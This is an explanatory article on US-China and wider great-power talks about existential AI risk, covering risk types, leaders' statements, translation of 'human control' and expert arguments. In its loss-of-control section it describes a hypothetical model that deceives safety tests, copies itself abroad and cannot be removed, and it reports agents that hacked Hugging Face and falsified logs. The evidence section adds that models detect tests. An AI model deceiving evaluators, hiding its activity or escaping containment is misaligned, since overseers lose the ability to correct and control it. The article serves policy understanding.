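# Great-power dialogue on existential risks from advanced AI, including the US-China talks

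## The risks, the powers involved and the forms that talks take

Great-power dialogue on existential risks from advanced AI means talks between the world's strongest states, above all the United States and China, about whether AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and what they might do together to prevent it. The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI intermittently since 2023. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a line for warning each other of AI incidents.

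Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. Researchers use the single word "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing is therefore about AI in general, and may or may not cover superintelligence.

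### Four dangers under one name

When governments speak of "AI risk", they often fail to distinguish between four dangers that differ in cause, severity and possible remedies.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that there is "no clear path to regaining control" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Suppose a company has a model do the research that produces its successors. One successor learns to pass its safety tests while pursuing aims that nobody gave it, copies itself to rented computers in several countries, and over some years comes to run so many factories and networks that no one can remove it. This is existential because people would get no second attempt, even if they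 did not go extinct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that they might survive on the margins of a world they no longer direct, with no way back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts cases in which people passively cede control as well as those in which AI systems actively undermine it.

Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* calls the incident unprecedented. It happened during a safety exercise, and the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The incident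 was a failure of containment, but a full loss of control would require agents that people could not stop afterwards.

Non-state groups could cause a catastrophe with an AI system that follows their instructions. In one hypothetical case, a sect of a dozen people, none of them a virologist, strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and uses its advice to make a virus that spreads like measles and kills far more often. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, though it is hard to assess how far the practical difficulties of laboratory work still protect the public. Most attacks would be lesser catastrophes, and misuse would be existential only if an engineered pandemic killed nearly everyone or left a civilisation that never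 recovered.

AI could cause accidental military escalation if a government mistakes a malfunction for an attack. For example, during a standoff over Taiwan, an AI agent might escape a Chinese company's test environment and cut the power to an American naval base, and commanders might take this for the start of a war and strike back. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, has published a warning that governments could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation, and a Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China says the same of malfunctioning AI systems. If such a conflict led to nuclear war, the deaths would come from nuclear weapons, so the danger is existential only if a nuclear war would be, and scholars disagree about that.

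Harm to jobs or information is the mildest of the four and the best documented. Examples would be a bank replacing its junior analysts with AI agents, or a fabricated recording of a candidate circulating two days before a close election. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment, and others that found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Such harm can be severe, but it is not existential, because later laws and elections can repair it. The distinction is somewhat blurred, though, since a society that hands its decisions to machines one at a time could gradually reach the passive kind of loss of control.

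The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger may do nothing for another. A telephone line between capitals would help with the naval base but hardly at all with a model that deceives its developers. Agreement about "AI risk" can also be limited to the less frightening risks. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the overlaps they put first concern algorithmic transparency and system reliability, which are far removed from the risk of extinction.

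US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both countries have reason to fear these risks. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts told ABC News that neither country would survive human extinction, but they doubted that two governments which see AI as a field of economic and military competition would cooperate much soon.

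### Why the subject belongs mostly to two countries

Only a few organisations, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Building one takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker in these estimates, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. American export controls, which legally limit sales of chips and chip-making tools abroad, account for part of that gap.

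The two countries are much closer in models. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China produced 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The best American model led China's best by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. China leads in AI publications, citations and patents. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Some of the leading researchers in American laboratories took their first degrees in China, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) used a sample of 675 authors from a top 2019 conference to find out whether they were returning to China.

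An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier AI work, and one that excluded either would miss a large part of it. The American lead in chips also affects what each side can accept, because a freeze on compute at present levels would lock in that lead.

Russia matters far more for its nuclear arsenal, which bears on accidental escalation, and its UN Security Council veto than for its AI industry. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes, but in AI diplomacy they have acted mainly as conveners. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and its AI Security Institute provides staff for the *International AI Safety Report*. France hosted the Paris summit in 2025. India hosted the 2026 summit and presses for fair access to compute and data, a priority for many poorer countries. The European Union has under 5% of the world's AI computing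 power, according to estimates reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Its influence comes from its laws, which companies must follow to sell models in its market. China, Britain, France, India and the EU all nominated experts to the panel that advises Bengio and colleagues on the *International AI Safety Report*, but the United States and Russia are not listed as having done so.

Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The AI ambitions of both the United States and China have therefore long depended on hardware from an island they might fight over.

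### From talking to restraint

Governments can respond to a shared danger in many ways short of signing a treaty. The steps below are ordered from least to most binding, and all the examples are invented.

| Step | What the governments take on | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Each side explains its concerns and promises nothing | Officials spend two days in Singapore describing how they test models for knowledge of pathogens |
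| Shared statement | Both endorse the same words, with no means of enforcing them | Two presidents declare that people must always be able to switch off an AI system |
| Incident channel | Each warns the other of a serious AI event over an agreed line | A duty officer in Washington tells Beijing that the agent jamming a Shanghai port escaped from a company's test and is not a military operation |
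| Confidence-building measure | Each gives notice or information that lowers the danger of misreading, without limiting what it may build | Each side announces naval exercises with autonomous drones a week ahead |
| Agreed limit | Both promise not to build or do a specified thing | Both forbid companies to let AI train its own successors without human approval |
| Verified limit | Both make such a promise and let the other check it | Inspectors read sealed meters in each other's largest data centres |

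The September 2026 summit produced an exchange of views and a promise to create an incident channel. In practice, the steps overlap. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore interviewed by The Straits Times, classes the notification scheme as a confidence-building measure. A red line (an AI behaviour or use that the parties say must never be allowed) can appear in a non-binding joint statement or in a strict agreement with inspections.

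Some forms of cooperation require more trust than others. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would leave red lines and limits on model releases until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an alert system can come before strategic trust, because both sides need only admit that they share vulnerabilities. These positions are compatible because a state loses little if its rival ignores a warning, but may lose a great deal if it keeps a limit while its rival cheats.

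Even the modest steps require domestic rules and agencies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, leaders' approval yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and follow up. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow scope, modeled on the two countries' existing talks on military safety at sea.

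The powers involved may also not want to reach the most ambitious form of talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote after the summit that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Verification, which means checking that the other party keeps an agreement, would require each state to open some of its most valuable sites to its chief rival.

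### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort meetings into tracks. Track 1 meetings are official talks between governments, and what delegates say there can commit a state. Track 2 meetings bring together scholars, scientists and former officials, who cannot commit a government. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials, who attend in a private capacity.

According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing in August 2026 with AI and trade on the agenda. The Chinese participants came from government agencies and think tanks, and the American side included the Asia Society. Track 2 meetings can go into more detail. At one round described in Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, experts worked through specific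 cases to understand what each side means by "loss of control", and ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Such work is harder for officials who have to defend every sentence afterwards, but Track 2 participants cannot make official commitments.

Who speaks for a government in Track 1 talks also indicates what it wants from them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a Chinese side that seemed to treat AI talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. It describes an American side, under the National Security Council and the State Department, that treated them as a specialised way of managing security risks. Two such delegations can disagree about whether the same meeting succeeded.

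### How to read two readouts of one meeting

After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, or readout, rather than a transcript. You can learn more by comparing the two summaries than by reading either alone, and the September 2026 summit is a good example to practice on. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose points Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted. The Chinese text is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

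The American and Chinese texts both include a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange (by November in the American version, in November in the Chinese), and a bilateral channel for incidents. This matching language is the best evidence of a real agreement, because each government has told its own public the same thing.

Some items appear in only one government's readout. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list does not mention this and uses "AI" throughout, which suggests at least that Beijing did not feel obliged to adopt the term. The White House also wrote that President Trump "advocated" arms control talks with Russia and China. If it had secured agreement, it would have written "agreed". Only the Chinese readout includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude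 a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Such items may be true, but each is one government's account and needs a second source.

Neither text defines what counts as an incident, a gap that Stan noticed in the American one. Neither mentions loss of control, extinction, or a limit on what anyone may build. The leaders may have discussed these subjects in private, but they announced no agreement on them.

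Small differences in wording can also be informative, both between the two governments' versions and over time. In the American version, Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while in the Chinese version it should honour its own commitment not to develop such weapons. After the leaders' meeting in May 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had put "respect", a word Chinese diplomats favour, before those terms.

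### The evidence and its weak points

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to produce. A president's call for human control of AI does not show what he would give up to secure it. Official records carry more weight because governments must answer for them, but officials choose what to include. Scholars who compare these records add their own judgments, and Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how far their coders agreed. They also collected their documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American material.

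States have to take a side when they vote at the United Nations, though negotiators have often softened the text until voting yes has few consequences. Reports of unofficial meetings show what informed people from both countries can agree on when they won't be held accountable for it, but these reports are usually written by the organisers, who have an interest in the meetings' success.

A state's conduct is harder to fake than its statements, because spending, export controls and weapons programmes all require it to give something up. But the same act can fit opposite beliefs, since a government may race to develop AI because it does not fear the technology or because it fears a rival's AI more. Formal models make the logic of a race explicit, but their results depend on the payoffs that the modeller assumes. Players in crisis simulations know that nobody will die, so they may not act as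 they would in a real crisis. Historical precedents such as nuclear hotlines are real events, but there are few of them. They also concern weapons that governments owned and could count, whereas private companies build most frontier AI.

Technical studies come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they too are flawed. Bengio and colleagues document that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation could miss a dangerous capability.

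## What heads of government have said

In 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak spoke openly about the risk that AI could cause human extinction, which few leaders have done since. In late 2026, the presidents of the two leading AI powers both addressed the dangers of AI. Xi Jinping asked that AI stay under human control, while Donald Trump first called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and then conceded that the technology needed watching. Neither president has offered to limit the AI his country builds.

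The table compares ten speakers. Two of them do not lead governments: JD Vance is the US vice-president and António Guterres the UN Secretary-General.

| Speaker | Named loss of control or extinction? | Commitment | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Loss of control, in July 2026 | Training and aid, no limits | Same formula since 2023 |
| Donald Trump | Both, to deny them | Audits agreed with companies | Softer on danger, same on regulation |
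| Joe Biden | Hinted at loss of control | Reporting rules, which Trump revoked | Little |
| Vladimir Putin | Uncontrolled development | None | From a race to eventual rules |
| Rishi Sunak | Both | A safety institute | Little while in office |
| Andy Burnham | Loss of control | A proposed international compact | Too recent to say |
| Emmanuel Macron | No | Investment | Added child protection |
| Narendra Modi | Raised machine superiority and set it aside | Hosting a summit | Little |
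| JD Vance | No | None | Little |
| António Guterres | Extinction-level risk, citing scientists | None he could make alone | More stress on weapons |

### From extinction to opportunity

In the best-known early remark, Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also told them that AI brings threats that are hard to predict and that no one should monopolise it, but people who quote him usually leave this out. In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he argued that AI research could not be stopped, just as gunpowder could not. He expected states to negotiate rules once they saw a threat in AI's uncontrolled development, as the nuclear powers had, but he did not offer to start negotiations.

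Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit. He warned that in the most extreme and unlikely cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", and he quoted scientists who had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told the public not to lose sleep over the risk, said the government would not rush to regulate, and announced a government institute to test models.

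Burnham returned to the theme on 30 November 2026 in a statement that the UK Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international compact and, according to Business Quarter, wants international principles before a British AI bill. Both prime ministers gave unusually frank warnings but were reluctant to legislate at home.

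Biden described the danger less specifically but took more action on it. He told the UN General Assembly on 19 September 2023 that people must govern AI and not let it govern them. The next month he signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in June 2023 that the world must take seriously the scientists who called AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. By September 2025, when he spoke to the Security Council, he put more emphasis on keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands. He can convene governments but cannot make commitments on their behalf. *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he attended the signing ceremony for China's new world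 AI organisation in July 2026.

The tone changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vance told leaders and executives there that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In a New York Times interview that May, he said part of his reasoning was that Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI if America paused and China did not. Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment and France's nuclear electricity ("plug, baby, plug"), and a year later in New Delhi he spoke about protecting children. Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, acknowledged that some people worry about machines more intelligent than humans, but said that humans alone hold the key to their future. He also offered to host the next summit.

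### Xi Jinping

Xi's position on AI risk predates his meetings with Trump about AI. On 18 October 2023, he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, to an audience made up mostly of delegations from developing countries. The initiative calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to ensure that it always remains under human control. On 25 April 2025, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, though he devoted much of the session to self-reliance in chips and software.

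He came closest to expressing the researchers' worry on 17 July 2026, when he spoke to foreign officials and companies at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), he asked how people are to "get along with thinking machines" and called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, AI centres with six regional groups of states, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, none of which would slow the development of a Chinese model. Right after asking for human control, he also objected to countries that overstretch "national security" in AI. Hürriyet Daily News reported this complaint alongside Washington's limits on chip exports.

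At the White House welcome ceremony on 24 September, Xi again used the formula "always under human control", saying both countries had a responsibility to keep AI that way (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). In the talks, he proposed jointly preventing "misuse and abuse", which are things people do with AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). He repeated the human-control formula to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times (2026).

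He had used the phrase "loss of control" in Shanghai, but the published accounts of these meetings do not show him using it. They gave AI its own paragraph in September but only one sentence in November, after narcotics, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

A US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports evidence pointing the other way: Beijing wants AI to permeate 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030, and a government spokesperson had just dismissed a proposal by the head of an American company to slow frontier development as unfair. But Xi could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still suspect that an American plan to slow down would keep China behind.

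### Donald Trump

Trump's statements are harder to reconcile, because he makes so many to such different audiences. As a candidate in February 2024, he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", with faked videos among his main concerns. On 23 July 2025, as president, he told technology leaders in Washington that the future "belongs to America", according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025). He also announced an AI action plan and signed three executive orders at the event.

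On 14 September 2026 he answered the heads of several AI companies, who had been asking for more government oversight. He posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes both remarks. In another post, which RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reproduces, he also mentioned robots marching into cities. His denial is about as direct a statement on extinction as any serving leader has made.

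The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. That is a much weaker claim, and many researchers who worry about AI would agree with it.

Trump addressed other governments at the UN on 22 September. RedState's *Trump* (2026), a partisan article that quotes the speech at length, reports that he rejected any global scheme of control, promised to encourage the technology and declared that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", which is close to what Putin said in 2017. But Trump also said in the speech that "we have to be careful".

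Two days later, hours before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, compares this with the Chinese readout, in which Trump tells Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so that remark rests on Beijing's account. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* described the two leaders' public comments that day as the first time they had jointly addressed warnings of a threat to humanity. That seems generous, since neither leader mentioned such a threat and Trump referred to AI only in passing.

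Trump softened his position after the summit. 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* describes an agreement he signed with technology companies in late September, covering internal monitoring, independent audits and safety committees on company boards. At a rally in Arizona on 14 October, he said that the technology could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 6 November, in a post courting states that want AI investment, he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*.

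On 19 November, Trump told the American network NBC that he and Xi agreed some minimal limits on AI would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong report *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026). In a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen the same day, he opposed regulating AI and called it almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed care, according to VOV's *Lãnh đạo Mỹ* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

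Between September and November, he went from calling the danger a hoax to calling it something worth watching. His positions on government regulation and on giving other countries a say did not change. Those positions matter more to a negotiator, so reports of a reversal overstate the change.

### Two vocabularies

Xi's and Trump's statements do not match well, partly because of translation. Official English versions use "human control" for at least three different Chinese phrases. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the Chinese texts: *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026) for the Shanghai speech, *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）* (2026) for the White House ceremony, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) for the talks that followed, and *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) for the Shenzhen meeting.

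| Occasion in 2026 | Chinese phrase | Close translation | Published English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, July, and Shenzhen, November | 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | "always under human control" (Shanghai) |
| White House ceremony, September | 始终受控于人 | always controlled by people | "always under human control" |
| White House talks, September | 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | keep up human management of AI technologies | "AI must be kept under human control" |

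*Kongzhi* (控制), in the first row, is the ordinary Chinese word for control, and the English is accurate. *Guankong* (管控), in the third row, is looser and closer to "manage" or "regulate". At the ceremony Xi used it for what the two countries should do with AI, and the English version said "manage". In Shenzhen he used it for handling disagreements between the two governments. An official who promises *guankong* is promising supervision, which is less than a guarantee that someone can always switch the system off. Even Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) words the sentence differently from the foreign ministry, as "maintain human control over AI technologies". Xi used the stronger word both before and after the September talks, so the choice of *guankong* in the third row was probably loose drafting and not a retreat.

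The larger uncertainty, which better translation would not resolve, is what people are supposed to control. "Human control" had a definite meaning in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the 2023 initiative, the phrase appears among instructions to developers about explainable and traceable systems, so it concerns products. In Shanghai it followed a warning about malicious use, and only the later remark about loss of control comes close to describing systems that act against everyone's wishes. None of these texts mentions superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Chinese or American officials could apply the phrase to superintelligence, but Xi has not done so in these texts.

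The formula also does not specify which humans should be in control. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" (可控) has often meant not dependent on foreign suppliers, as in the slogan "independent and controllable". A powerful model that perfectly obeyed one government would meet Xi's standard but might still terrify other governments.

Trump mostly uses "control" to describe what foreigners or regulators would do to American companies. His own term is "guardrail", which he has used to mean himself and, later, the Justice Department. Prosecutors can deter people from misusing AI, but they cannot help against a system that nobody can switch off. Trump and Xi are fairly close on misuse, since Xi also asked Trump to help prevent "misuse and abuse".

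Trump and Xi also differ over the name of the technology. Trump told the UN that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an executive order now directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", and quotes a White House spokesperson on wanting a name that reflects the technology's promise. Trump said Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint, Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". Xinhua appears to have followed that position. In its September readout, Trump talks about artificial intelligence (人工智能). In the November report by 杨 and 王, he talks about super intelligence (超级智能), while Xi keeps the old term.

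This could cause trouble if the talks reach the most dangerous systems. 超级智能 was already the Chinese title of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that escape human control. Negotiators who wanted to restrict only such machines would now need another name for them in both languages. Governments can also use the same term to mean different things. After the May 2026 summit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that the two governments defined "strategic stability" differently.

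### Are speeches only cheap talk?

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it cannot easily be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such a message can still inform a listener, but only as far as the two parties' interests coincide. By that standard these statements deserve little trust. Xi gains from calling for human control whatever he believes, because it makes China look responsible and requires no sacrifice from him. Trump gains from calling the danger a hoax, because he wants states to welcome data centres. Two weeks after the hoax posts he signed an agreement on auditing AI companies, so the posts were a poor guide to his conduct.

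A leader's words can bind the officials below him to some extent, but in the cases below officials acted on something specific the leader had said, such as a name, a task force or an institute. A general phrase such as "always under human control" gives them much less to act on. The monitoring, warning and emergency systems that Xi listed for the Politburo in 2025 reappear in the same order in his Shanghai speech, and Chinese officials build plans around phrases of this kind. American agencies now have orders to change the name they use for AI. By early November the Justice Department, which Trump called a "guardrail", had a Super Intelligence Task Force. Sunak's institute has outlasted his government.

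Another reply is that speeches change what people can discuss at home. A phrase from Xi about loss of control makes it politically safer for Chinese scientists to study it, and the word "hoax" makes the subject awkward for Republicans who are worried. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure. Political scientists have better evidence on threats of war. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders suffer politically at home for backing down from public threats. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out. But voters can punish a leader only for breaking a promise they can recognise. Johnson softened "hoax" in one press appearance, and nobody could prove that Xi had broken his formula.

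The objection that leaders can make such statements without committing to anything is therefore strongest on restraint, where it matters most. A statement that showed commitment would name something the speaker's own country will give up, and neither Xi nor Trump has made one.

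## What former officials, scholars and company heads argue

People outside government have been more specific than Xi or Trump, partly because their statements don't commit a government to anything. Some want broad cooperation, arguing that no country would be safe from an AI system that nobody could stop. Others think the two rivals can only exchange technical methods, or that talks mostly help the other side. Since September 2026, most of the attention has gone to a more concrete dispute over whether American companies can risk slowing down if Chinese companies do not.

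### The case for broad cooperation

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made the best-known early case for US-China talks on AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which Foreign Affairs published in October 2023, weeks before Kissinger died. They argued from the nuclear age, when American and Soviet leaders wanted to defeat each other but agreed to limits and regular communication because they saw that a nuclear war would destroy both countries. Kissinger and Allison claimed that unconstrained AI could also bring catastrophe, and that only the United States and China had the talent and computing power to build the most advanced systems. They concluded that the two countries had a narrow window to agree on guidelines before the technology spread.

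Kissinger and Allison proposed that Biden and Xi first compare privately how each saw the risks and what each was doing about them, with a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them. They thought an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might follow much later. They admitted that the nuclear analogy is imperfect, because private companies build AI, software is easy to copy and the technology changes faster than diplomats usually work.

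The argument holds only if losing control of AI would be a disaster for everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, defended that premise at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He expected little cooperation on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, since governments use these against each other. But he argued that no government wants AI to take over, so a country that learned how to prevent it would gladly tell the others. He also suggested that the methods for making an AI system benevolent may be largely separate from those for making it smarter, which would let a country share how to make AI benevolent while keeping secret how to make it smarter.

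Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned with 22 other researchers that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), appeared in Science. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Yao and another of the 25, Xue Lan, teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also describes an essay in which researchers at CICIR, an old and respected foreign policy institute in Beijing, argue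 that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules.

A shared interest in avoiding disaster may not be enough. Suppose officials in Beijing put the chance of losing control of AI at 2% if they race, but are certain that the United States would dominate China if they don't. They might well race, even though they want to avoid disaster as much as anyone. Kissinger and Allison have a partial answer, because governments can compare their estimates of the danger before agreeing on one.

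Hinton's separation of safety from capability is more doubtful. Researchers first developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it then made chatbots commercially useful. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues took up this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) and judged research on verification and on shared protocols to be among the more suitable for rivals to do together. That leaves a good deal to work on, but less than Hinton hoped to share.

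### The case for a narrow exchange

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, want technical experts from the US and Chinese governments to meet regularly, without bargaining. They think that the countries don't trust each other enough to negotiate limits, that some AI risks are narrow enough to treat as technical problems, and that each country benefits from handling these risks better whatever the other does. The experts would start with models that enable cyberattacks, models that make it easier to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare ways to test for these dangers before release and ways to reduce them, including methods of keeping a model inside a safe environment.

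MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither government adopts a test or a restraint only because the other has promised to do so. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for the policy, so the two had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip sales, open-source models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. Almost all Chinese models are open source, so Beijing would see American pressure on open-source models as an attempt to make its companies less competitive.

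Several Chinese scholars want something similar. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a dialogue about terminology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai adds that the exchange must be reciprocal, because China would not accept a minor place in a risk assessment system that Washington had designed alone.

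Some supporters of talks want more than this. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would seek agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft.

Parallel action works only for precautions a government would take anyway. Any government has its own reasons to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, but it may be willing to slow its AI companies only if its rival does the same, which requires an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave such limits for later, which is sensible diplomacy if there are years left to negotiate them. They give no timetable, and some company heads now measure the time left in months.

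### The case against talking

In May 2026 Semafor asked US senators about the planned AI dialogue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. He seems to think that the United States is ahead, that its lead depends on knowledge that can leak, and that any meeting gives China a chance to collect some of it. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported the administration's plan. Andy Kim of New Jersey, also a Democrat and a former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details.

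Other sceptics worry more about speed than about leaks. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it, and he wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), the commentator Elliot Leavy agreed with Trump that what matters is who wins.

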